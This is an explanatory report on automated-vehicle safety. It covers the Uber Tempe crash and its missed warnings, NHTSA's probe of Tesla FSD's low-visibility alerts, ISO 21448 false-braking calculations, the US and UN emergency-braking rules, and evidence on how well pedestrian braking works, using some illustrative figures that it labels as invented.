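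Uber was right that one operator could handle the note-taking, but a second operator also watches the road and makes it much harder for the first to stream a television programme. The lone operator also had to look away from the road to use the tablet. When Uber went from two operators to one, the car's own emergency braking was off and its replacement waited a second before acting, so the operator's attention was the only remaining safeguard against a mistake like the one that killed Herzberg.

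### What an earlier warning could have achieved

An operator who looks up has to see the pedestrian, decide what to do and brake. The table shows, for warnings at different moments, the longest this could take with the car still stopping before it reached Herzberg. Full braking means slowing at 9 metres per second squared, the average that Tempe police calculated for this car on this road, and firm braking means slowing at 5.

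| Moment of the warning | Distance to Herzberg | Time to respond, full braking | Time to respond, firm braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detection, 5.6 s | 107 m | 4.3 s | 3.4 s |
| Second change of category, 4.2 s | 80 m | 2.9 s | 2.0 s |
| Volvo's own warning, 2.5 s | 48 m | 1.3 s | 0.4 s |
| Start of action suppression, 1.2 s | 22 m | Under 0.1 s | None |
| Actual alert, 0.2 s | 4 m | None | None |

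A warning at first detection would probably have saved Herzberg. Drivers take about 2.3 seconds on average to respond to an urgent alert, according to a figure quoted after the Tongling crash. Nineteen minutes before the collision, Vasquez took control three seconds after the car alerted her that the software was disengaging. If she had responded as quickly to a warning at first detection, she could have stopped even without braking fully. A warning at the second change of category would have come slightly too late for her to stop, though slowing down might have let Herzberg walk clear.

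Taking the wheel after a familiar alert is easier than spotting Herzberg in her dark coat at night. The car was still coming out of a bend 5.6 seconds before impact, where even attentive drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. The warning would therefore have had to show the operator where to look. Herzberg becomes visible on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found that the street lights made the road much easier to see than the video suggests.

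The NTSB concluded that, even without a warning, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

### How many false warnings

At first detection, the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle that wasn't in the car's way. A rule that warned the operator at that moment would also have warned about nearly every other car on the road. Nobody has published how often Uber's software changed an object's category, so estimating how often a narrower rule would warn the operator requires assumptions. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and a loop took Vasquez about 24 minutes, but the figures below for warnings per loop are invented.

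| Rule for warning the operator | Warnings per loop | Warnings in 50,000 loops | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any newly detected object | 50 | 2,500,000 | 28 seconds |
| An object in the road that changes category twice | 1 | 50,000 | 24 minutes |
| The same, if its stored positions lead into the car's lane | 1 in 20 loops | 2,500 | 8 hours |

The first rule is useless, because an operator would stop noticing a warning that came twice a minute. The second would be tolerable by the standards of city buses, where Shield+ showed drivers about 11 yellow lights an hour. But by the same base-rate arithmetic as for bus warnings, if only one warning in 50,000 came before a fatal collision, operators would soon expect to see no danger when they looked up. Some of the other warnings would still be useful, since operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

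Only the third rule looks good on both counts, and it needs the tracking history that Uber's software discarded. With that history, though, the car wouldn't have needed the operator. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from Herzberg and could have stopped by braking at 2.7 metres per second squared, which passengers would hardly have found alarming. A false alarm would have caused a gentle slowdown.

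A warning rule could still have helped with objects whose path the software couldn't predict, though operators might have come to rely on the warnings and watched the road less.

### Cause and blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also cited Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against operator complacency, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager and no formal safety plan. The NTSB's other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

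Arizona's rules relied heavily on the person at the wheel. On 1 March 2018, the governor ordered companies that tested cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the car could bring itself to a safe stop if its software failed. The order did not require this statement when someone was on board, so Uber never had to explain to the state how its operators would stay attentive.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) imposed three years of supervised probation from 28 July 2023, and the court could treat the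 offence as a misdemeanour if she completed it. "The defendant had one job and one job only", the prosecutor told the judge, according to NHPR. Her lawyer replied that a crash had been only a matter of time because Uber sent her out alone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed these arguments or decided which phone she had been looking at.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). Its main changes were:

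- The software kept an object's earlier positions when the category changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crossing.
- Uber removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even if that would only soften a collision.
- Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency.
- Two people rode in each car again, with at most four hours per shift in the driver's seat.
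- A camera sounded a chime when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, at 88 metres, and would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Engineers had revised that software with this crash in mind, so the result shows that they fixed this failure but is much weaker evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

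NTSB also asked whether removing action suppression, which Uber said it had added because of false alarms, had led to more of them. Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking. That is encouraging, but a car at 40 km/h needs less than a third of the stopping distance it needs at 72 km/h, so its software can wait longer for better evidence before braking hard. Uber didn't test whether the same would hold at the speed of the crash that killed Herzberg.

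## Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

Tesla has put an alert for uncertain perception, which Uber's test car lacked, into millions of cars on public roads. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route on city streets and motorways. Despite the name, it is Level 2 driver assistance. If low sun, fog or dust blinds the cameras, a degradation detection system is supposed to detect this and alert the driver.

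The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating since October 2024 whether this low-confidence warning works. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

### Cameras alone

Tesla stopped fitting forward radar in May 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). FSD now relies only on cameras. Tesla developed the degradation detection system when it began this change, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

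Fog and dust block radio waves much less than light, and glare from a low sun doesn't affect radar. A second sensor also provides a check on the first. If the radar detects something solid 80 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them must be wrong, and the car can warn the driver without identifying which. A car with only cameras has to use the image itself to determine whether it is good enough to drive by.

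Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that a second sensor does more harm than good. In a 2021 post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). In private messages that Electrek later published, he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. Electrek's writer disputes this and reports that Tesla engineers had warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

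Musk's argument is somewhat persuasive about driving, because a car that brakes whenever its sensors disagree will often brake unnecessarily. It is a much weaker argument against warning drivers about the sensors, since disagreement between them is the evidence needed for such a warning.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's first summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of poor visibility. By March 2026 the agency had counted nine such crashes, with one death and one injury. Its estimate of the number of affected cars had grown from 2.4 million to 3,203,754, which covers every Tesla in the United States that has ever run FSD.

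NHTSA reported four main findings when it opened the engineering analysis, in a document also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026):

- In the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both.
- Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes with the same problems. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.
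- Tesla had since updated the degradation detection system. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.
- Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying all crashes with FSD engaged in a uniform way. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA says these data "raise concerns" about both the original system and the updated one. It has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

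In the second finding, the car failed to detect the vehicle ahead, and the software meant to detect poor visibility also missed the poor conditions. A supervising driver then has almost no sign of a problem, because a car that has lost track of the vehicle in front keeps its speed just as it would on a clear road.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is weak evidence of how good the warning is. Most of those cars were probably in clear weather most of the time, and the number of miles FSD has driven in fog or glare isn't public. Starting an investigation from crashes can also make the warning look worse than it is, because a driver who gets a timely alert and slows down has no crash to report, so the investigation will mostly find warnings that failed.

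The count of nine crashes may also be too low. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, identified numerous crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they happened. A 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office points out that a car may send Tesla no data if a crash destroys its communications equipment, which would hide some of the worst cases. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) shows that none of the nine crashes came from a consumer complaint, which is unsurprising because a driver who never got an alert may not know that the car should have given one.

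NHTSA is still adding cases. In December 2025, it asked Tesla for data on 22 reported incidents (Tesla, *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). In March 2026, it asked for data on eight (Tesla, *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). The engineering analysis will look at six recent incidents that may be related.

### The death in November 2023

In the one fatal crash among the nine, a Tesla struck a pedestrian on 28 November 2023. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the car, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged, had driven into an area of poor visibility. NHTSA's summaries give neither the car's speed nor the timing of any alert. For the Uber crash in Tempe, by contrast, the NTSB published the software's classifications, timed to a tenth of a second.

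According to NHTSA, Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing the update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the death prompted the update, though NHTSA doesn't say so. More than twenty months later, the agency still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

### From red to yellow

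In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA mentions the change in a question to Tesla but has published no finding on whether it made the alert less safe.

There are good reasons to soften an alert. A red message with a chime can quickly cause alarm fatigue if it appears every time the sun is low and nothing happens. Designers often reserve red and sound for moments when the driver must act at once, as Rosco and Mobileye did on city buses. When cameras are degraded, the driver usually needs only to look up and perhaps slow down.

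But a driver has to look at the screen to notice a silent message, and the uncertainty bar in the head-up display study failed to draw people away from their videos. Without the chime, a driver looking at a phone is the most likely to miss the alert, and needs it more than a driver who is already watching the road in fog.

The change can't have contributed to the pedestrian's death, because it came the following year. It isn't clear from NHTSA's summaries whether any of the other eight crashes happened after the change.

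### What NHTSA wants to know

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA now focuses more on the warning than it did in the first phase. In October 2024 it described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. It now describes a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

The agency counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it, so the investigation still includes crashes in which the system switched itself off just before impact. The agency excludes conditions the car can handle itself, such as ordinary rain, which the wipers clear, and darkness, for which the car has headlights.

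The table separates what NHTSA has reported from what it has only asked.

| Subject | What NHTSA has reported | What NHTSA has asked |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras | What confidence value triggers each alert, how many true and false detections the software makes, and which conditions it can't recognise |
| Timing | Some alerts came too late for the driver to react | How long the system takes to recognise an obstruction, to alert the driver and to disengage |
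| Alert design | The alert changed from red to yellow in 2024 and lost its chime | Why Tesla made the change, and what studies it did on safety |
| False braking | No finding in this case | What Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether misses rose as a result |
| Drivers' understanding | Drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they had to step in | Whether 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk overstate what FSD can do |

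Before a car goes on sale, UN Regulation 171 requires its manufacturer to address the conditions that the system can't recognise. In the United States, NHTSA is asking about such conditions for cars that have been on the road for years.

NHTSA's question about false braking is probably the most revealing. If Tesla made the software less ready to slow down in haze because drivers complained, the same adjustment could have made it less ready to register real fog, and NHTSA asks Tesla to describe any such trade-off. On the day it sent the letter, the agency also closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That judgement concerned a particular set of cars, but if needless braking in poor visibility is also fairly harmless, Tesla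 has less reason to accept missed fog in order to avoid it.

NHTSA also wants everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already handed over. The agency says the document appears relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly analyzes cases that radar catches and cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the title.

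### What Tesla tells regulators and what it tells drivers

Tesla's main defence is that the driver is responsible and knows it. The company says on its website that the features need active supervision and don't make the car autonomous (ABC News, *Tesla self-driving crash reports prompt NHTSA investigation*). In a separate investigation into traffic violations with FSD engaged, Tesla has also argued that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready at all times to intervene (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*).

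NHTSA had already objected in May 2024 that Tesla's publicity contradicts these instructions. NHTSA's e-mail to the company, attached to *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), lists posts that Tesla had shared or endorsed, including one about a man who let FSD drive him 13 miles to hospital during a heart attack. The agency called such posts "lost opportunities to temper enthusiasm" and asked Tesla to make its messages consistent with its instructions.

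The 15 statements in the July 2026 letter come from Tesla's website and from posts by Tesla and Musk. Tesla has to say whether each one matches what FSD can do in testing and on the road, and whether it implies more capability than FSD has. Two are about visibility. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post whose video included the claim that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Others are about driver attention. When asked about texting at the wheel, Musk answered that it was possible "depending on context of surrounding traffic", and he praised a video of a driver making espresso with the steering wheel out of reach.

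Statements like these can weaken a warning even when it works. A driver who thinks FSD can handle whiteouts may read "FSD Degraded" as a note about comfort, since the driver can already see the fog and the car is still driving. The driver can't see how much of the road the car can no longer detect, so the message has to convey that on its own.

Tesla also uses a cabin camera to check the driver's eyes. Digital Trends (2026) reports that, according to Tesla's manual, this check doesn't work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the eyes. Many drivers put on sunglasses when the sun is low, so the check can fail in the same glare that blinds the cameras facing the road.

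Tesla calls its technical answer to glare "direct photon-counting". In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed the first phase of its investigation, NHTSA notes that Tesla described this in April 2025 as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation glare causes. The phrase probably means that the network uses the camera sensor's raw readings, without the processing that makes an image look right to people. That processing can wash out detail near a bright light, so skipping it makes sense, but doing so can't recover light that never reached the lens. Fog and dust scatter the light from a stopped lorry before it gets to the camera, and Tesla's claim, as NHTSA reports it, covers only glare.

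The agency has asked which cars have the feature, whether it would have helped in each crash, and whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds for its visibility alerts when it introduced the feature. Better images would justify fewer alerts, but if Tesla raised the threshold and the images improved less than expected, drivers would get fewer warnings while the cameras still saw poorly.

### After the August deadline

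Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer NHTSA's 24 requests. A week before the deadline, it asked for more time on eight of them, and the next day NHTSA extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes, the confidence values that trigger alerts, and false braking. The requests on the yellow alert and on counts of true and false detections were still due on 12 August.

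None of Tesla's answers appears to be public, and by early December 2026 NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation. Electrek reports that an engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months, which would mean a result by about September 2027.

The figures Tesla gives NHTSA may stay secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to permanently withhold the first-phase answers it had marked confidential. It argued that competitors could use them to improve their own cars and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. A later answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, Land Line counted 55 documents on the investigation's web page, nearly all of them either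 fully redacted or requests for redaction.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because crash files contain personal details and software design has commercial value. It is harder to see what a competitor would gain from knowing how often the alert fails to detect fog, the figure that drivers and other road users have most reason to want.

### Which numbers would locate the fault

A late warning can have several causes, each needing a different repair. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 105 km/h towards a stopped vehicle in haze. A driver who takes 2.3 seconds to respond to an alert and then brakes fully, at 8 metres per second squared, needs 120 metres to stop. The alert must therefore come at least 4.1 seconds before the car would hit the vehicle. The four logs below are invented and use a threshold of 0.7 on the software's score for poor visibility.

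| Crash | Score for poor visibility | Alert to the driver | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never rises above 0.3 | None | Detection |
| B | Passes 0.5 at 9 seconds before impact, and 0.7 at 1.5 seconds | 1 second before impact | Threshold |
| C | Passes 0.7 at 9 seconds | 1 second before impact | Delay between detection and alert |
| D | Passes 0.7 at 9 seconds | 8.5 seconds before impact, yellow and silent; the driver doesn't react | Alert design, or the driver's attention |

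Preventing crashes like A would take a better detector or another kind of sensor, since no reasonable threshold would be as low as 0.3. Tesla could prevent crashes like B by lowering the threshold and crashes like C by removing the delay. A red message and a chime would have made a difference only in D.

NHTSA's published finding is that the system gave no alert until immediately before the crash, which fits B and C equally well. Its summaries describe no crash like D. If none of the nine crashes was like D, the change from red to yellow didn't cause them, although it could still matter in crashes the agency hasn't yet examined. The agency has requested each crash's alerts and the time between the last alert and the impact, which would distinguish D from the other cases. To tell B from C, it also needs to know how the score changed over time. The letter asks for the time between recognition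 and alert, which would reveal a delay like the one in C. It doesn't specifically ask for each crash's score history, though its broad request for any other relevant data may cover it.

The threshold also has to be reported with counts of correct and incorrect detections. For example, cars with FSD might drive for 1,000 hours and encounter 200 periods of seriously poor visibility (these figures are also invented).

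| Threshold | Spells detected, of 200 | False alerts | Hours of driving per false alert | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 140 | 50 | 20 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 170 | 500 | 2 | 25% |

If Tesla's counts looked like this, a threshold of 0.9 would be hard to defend, because lowering it to 0.7 would catch 50 more spells of poor visibility and add one false alert per 25 hours of driving. The case for going down to 0.5 would be much less clear, since drivers would get a false alert every two hours. Poor visibility is far more common than an imminent collision, so even a fairly sensitive setting can give mostly true alerts, which the collision warnings on buses could not.

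NHTSA has asked Tesla for the error counts and threshold of two versions of the software, and for the dates of any adjustments and the reasons for them. Error counts at the threshold Tesla chose would show how often the alert fails, but not whether a better threshold was available. To determine that, the agency would need the score for each example. It would also need separate error counts for fog, glare and dust, because a detector trained on thousands of images of low sun and a handful of dust storms could have a good overall record and be useless in dust. In its letter, NHTSA asks how many training and test images show each condition, but doesn't explicitly request separate error counts.

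A car can warn about poor visibility before any obstacle appears. With 80 metres of visibility on a dry road, a driver who responds as quickly as in the example can stop within the distance they can see only at speeds below about 79 km/h. An alert on entering the fog gives that driver perhaps half a minute to slow down before meeting anything, and if the car slows by itself, the driver doesn't have to react quickly. NHTSA has therefore asked what the car does with its brakes and steering before it disengages.

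Tesla could settle the question about the yellow alert from its own records by comparing the share of drivers who slowed down or took over within, say, five seconds of the message before the 2024 change with the share after it. With millions of cars, even a small drop would be clear if the threshold for showing the message had stayed the same.

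## Automatic braking for pedestrians

A visibility alert like Tesla's leaves the braking to the driver. With automatic emergency braking, the car brakes when a collision is imminent, and the driver can cancel the braking. Handing over authority to the driver, one of the remedies in ISO 21448, takes time, and automatic braking avoids that delay. It would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg in Tempe if Uber had not switched off the Volvo's own system. But a false alarm causes an emergency stop in traffic instead of a beep.

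### Three thresholds

An annex to the 2019 edition of ISO 21448 works through an example of how engineers can limit false braking. ISO offers it as an illustration, so manufacturers don't have to follow it. The example reduces emergency braking to three quantities:

- the probability of existence, P_E, which is how confident the system is that there is an object ahead
- the probability of collision, P_C, which is how likely the car is to hit it
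- the time to collision, TTC.

The car brakes when P_E and P_C are both above their thresholds and TTC is below its threshold. A person waiting at the kerb certainly exists, but the probability of collision is low, so the car doesn't brake. A pedestrian crossing 100 metres ahead may pass both probability tests, but the driver still has plenty of time to slow down. When a manhole cover returns a strong radar echo, the car really is about to drive over it, so only a low probability of existence can prevent an emergency stop.

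If the existence threshold is 0.9 and the system assigns a woman pushing a bicycle an existence probability of 0.6, the car won't brake for her, however close she is. It also won't brake if the system mispredicts her path and therefore estimates a low probability of collision.

The time threshold can't be very short. The car in ISO's example brakes at up to 0.9 g (8.8 metres per second squared), and its deceleration builds up at 15 metres per second cubed. It needs about 15 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it has to start braking at least 1.1 seconds before a collision. From 80 km/h it has to start at least 1.5 seconds before, which leaves less time to collect evidence.

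### How much false braking is tolerable

ISO's safety goal for its example car is to avoid unintended braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds. In that time, the car loses about 3 km/h, which its occupants would feel as a jolt. Longer braking counts as hazardous if an attentive driver would see no need for it. The system can reduce the car's speed by up to 50 km/h, which takes about 1.9 seconds.

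The main danger of unnecessary braking is a collision from behind. ISO therefore models two cars travelling at the same speed on a straight road when the front car brakes for no reason. A computer simulates this many times, drawing the gap between the cars and the rear driver's reaction time from known distributions. If both cars are doing 50 km/h, one second apart, and the rear driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the rear car hits the front one, which has already stopped, at about 40 km/h. With a gap of more than 1.5 seconds, the rear car would have stopped in time.

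The simulation gives P(v, δv), the share of false brakings at speed *v* that end in a collision with a speed difference of δv. The next step is to work out from accident statistics how far cars normally travel between rear-end collisions:

C_v = C_a × N × K / A_v

N is the number of cars, K is the average distance each one covers in a year, and A_v is the number of rear-end collisions a year on roads with speed limit *v*. C_a is a safety factor. The distance the manufacturer has to test is then

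D_v = C_v × Σ P(v, δv)

where the sum runs over all the possible speed differences and so gives the total share of false brakings that end in a collision. The system meets the target if it brakes falsely no more than once in D_v kilometres.

ISO gives no input figures, so this example uses invented ones. Ten million cars each cover 12,000 km a year, or 120 billion km in total, and there are 40,000 rear-end collisions a year on roads with a 50 km/h limit. That is one collision every 3 million km. If 20% of false brakings at this speed end in a collision and the safety factor is 1, the target is one false braking every 600,000 km.

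For a single driver, that is one false braking in 50 years. If all ten million cars had the system and only just met the target, however, there would be 200,000 false brakings a year, causing 40,000 collisions, as many as happen already. ISO reasons that the public accepts the existing rate, but these collisions would add to it, except where automatic braking prevents others. ISO also says that when a false alarm occurs in a customer's car, the manufacturer has to judge separately whether to act, even if the system has met the target.

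Driving 600,000 km without a false braking is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a system that brakes falsely once every 600,000 km on average would pass that test 37% of the time. Raising the safety factor to 3 lengthens the test to 1.8 million km and reduces that chance to 5%. ISO's sample test plan puts 5% of the driving in fog, or 30,000 km of the original 600,000, so a fault that appears only in fog could easily go undetected.

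If two sensors make independent errors, each can be validated with less driving. This is another reason to pair radar with a camera, besides the check radar provides in poor visibility.

The calculation covers only false braking. A car that never braked would meet the target perfectly, so regulators also need tests for misses.

### What the American and UN rules require

The American rule on automatic emergency braking is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), published in eCFR, the official online text of US regulations, as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. It will apply to nearly all new cars and light trucks. UN Regulation 152 applies only to cars that have such a system. Each country decides whether to make the system compulsory, and the European Union has done so. The UN comparison below uses UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 152 de las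 Naciones Unidas* (2024), the Spanish text of the regulation's second series of amendments.

| Subject | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A sound and a red symbol, with no minimum time before the braking | For a car ahead, at least 0.8 seconds before the braking, or no later than the braking if the danger appears too late for that |
| Override | No clause | The driver can override at any time by a deliberate action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor |
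| Switching off | No off switch, except in police vehicles. The system may also go off in tow mode, in low-range four-wheel drive or when it conflicts with another system | The manufacturer may provide a switch, and a signal must show that the system is off |
| Blocked sensor | The car must check continuously and show a warning light | The car must show a failure warning when it detects a blocked or misaligned sensor |
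| False braking | Two track tests at 80 km/h | The design must avoid emergency braking without imminent danger, and the authority assesses this for a list of situations |

Even the UN minimum of 0.8 seconds isn't meant to give a driver time to take over. At 50 km/h the car covers 11 metres in that time, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react will still be moving a foot to the brake when the car starts braking.

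In the American standard's pedestrian tests, the car must warn the driver and avoid touching the dummy without any braking by the driver. The car travels at up to 60 km/h when an adult dummy crosses its path, up to 55 km/h when the dummy stands in its path, and up to 65 km/h when the dummy walks along its path in the same direction. These tests also take place in the dark, at no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, and the car must pass them with its low beams and again with its high beams.

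In the hardest daylight test, a child dummy walks out at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars, which can be as close as 2.2 metres to the middle of the test car's path. The child covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds. At 50 km/h, the highest speed in this test, the car travels 22 metres in that time. By ISO's braking figures, it needs 15 of those metres to stop, which leaves half a second to recognise the child. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond to the child's appearance would start braking a tenth of a second before the collision.

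The tests exclude rain, fog and a low sun ahead, so a car can pass all of them and still miss pedestrians in the conditions that led to the Tesla investigation. FMVSS 127 requires a warning light whenever the system reduces its own performance below the required level, but as with the UN rules on system boundaries, the light helps only if the system detects the problem.

The false-braking tests are narrow too. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers trenches during road works. In the other, it drives between two parked cars with 4.5 metres between their front wheels. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. Neither test includes a shadow or a picture of a person.

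The two rules deal differently with drivers who are annoyed by false warnings and braking. UNECE says in the introduction to its rule that these shouldn't be so common that drivers are tempted to switch the system off. Drivers can also switch it off by accident, because turning off stability control also turns off emergency braking in some cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Supplements to the original text and 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to require two deliberate actions in those cars. The American standard bans the off switch for nearly everyone, which makes false braking a bigger problem for the drivers who experience it.

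FMVSS 127 doesn't give drivers a right to override automatic braking. Its testers release the accelerator within half a second of the warning, unless cruise control is on, so the tests don't cover what the car does if a driver keeps pressing the pedal. In the summary of its original rule, NHTSA does describe a system that adds force when the driver brakes too weakly.

### A deadline that may move to 2031

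NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. It estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent at least 24,000 injuries. Carmakers petitioned for changes. In November 2024 the agency clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in the test with the hidden child and denied the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

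The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, sued in January 2025. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that the court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to 1 September 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* gives September 2032 as the new date for small manufacturers, and says the proposal would add procedures to check that a car can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although some trade publications reported the extension as settled.

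Most new cars already have automatic braking, so the dispute is about how well it must work. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the carmakers' group calls the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology. It objects especially to the requirement to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h, and expects unpredictable braking that will confuse drivers. The objection has some merit, because a car that must stop from a higher speed has to start braking earlier, when the driver may still intend to steer round the obstacle. Above 80 km/h, however, the test includes moderate braking by the driver, so the car doesn't have to do all the braking.

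A more specific reason for delay is that cars of model year 2025 had trouble at high speeds and in low light in NHTSA's own tests, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates call the extension unnecessary. The extension would give carmakers two more years to sell cars without proven braking for pedestrians at night.

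### Fewer pedestrian crashes, but not on dark roads

Automatic braking is easier to study than the warnings on city buses. Millions of cars have it, so researchers can count crashes rather than alarms.

In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, used police reports to compare cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. She chose models on which it was optional. One comparison was of pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle per year. She also compared each group's pedestrian crashes with its crashes of a kind the system can't influence, which allows for the possibility that one group was driven more.

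Under both methods, cars with the system had 25 to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 29 to 30% fewer that injured someone. People who pay for a safety option may also drive more carefully, and neither method fully accounts for that.

Cicchino found no evidence of a benefit in the dark without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning. About three quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark, so a system that prevents a quarter of pedestrian crashes may prevent a much smaller share of deaths.

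Newer studies found smaller effects. PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, reported in 2025 that automatic braking for pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%. Ordinary automatic braking roughly halved crashes into the car ahead. In Sweden, Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall (2023) found an 8% reduction in pedestrian crashes, too small to distinguish from chance, and no benefit in darkness.

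Part of the difference arises because PARTS counted cyclists as well as pedestrians. Braking for a person is probably also harder than braking for a car, which is bigger, reflects radar better and usually stays in the lane for several seconds before the danger arises. The evidence supports a modest benefit in daylight and on lit streets, but gives no reason to expect one on unlit roads from the systems studied so far, which is why the American tests in darkness matter.

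### Braking for nothing

However, cars and lorries have also braked with nothing in the way. France raised the problem at a UN working party in September 2025, after a fatal crash in Paris and hundreds of reports to its market surveillance authority, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025). The carmakers' international association replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator. It also pointed out that the car in Paris had been doing 140 km/h, and doubted that the braking rules were the main cause. The working party agreed to hold a workshop on the data in January 2026.

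False braking has also led to recalls. In 2019 Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3 cars in the United States because a programming error could make the system detect an obstacle that wasn't there. In ISO's terms, the probability of existence was wrong. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused errors in the measured speed of other vehicles, which could make a collision seem imminent. Both companies issued new software to fix the problem.

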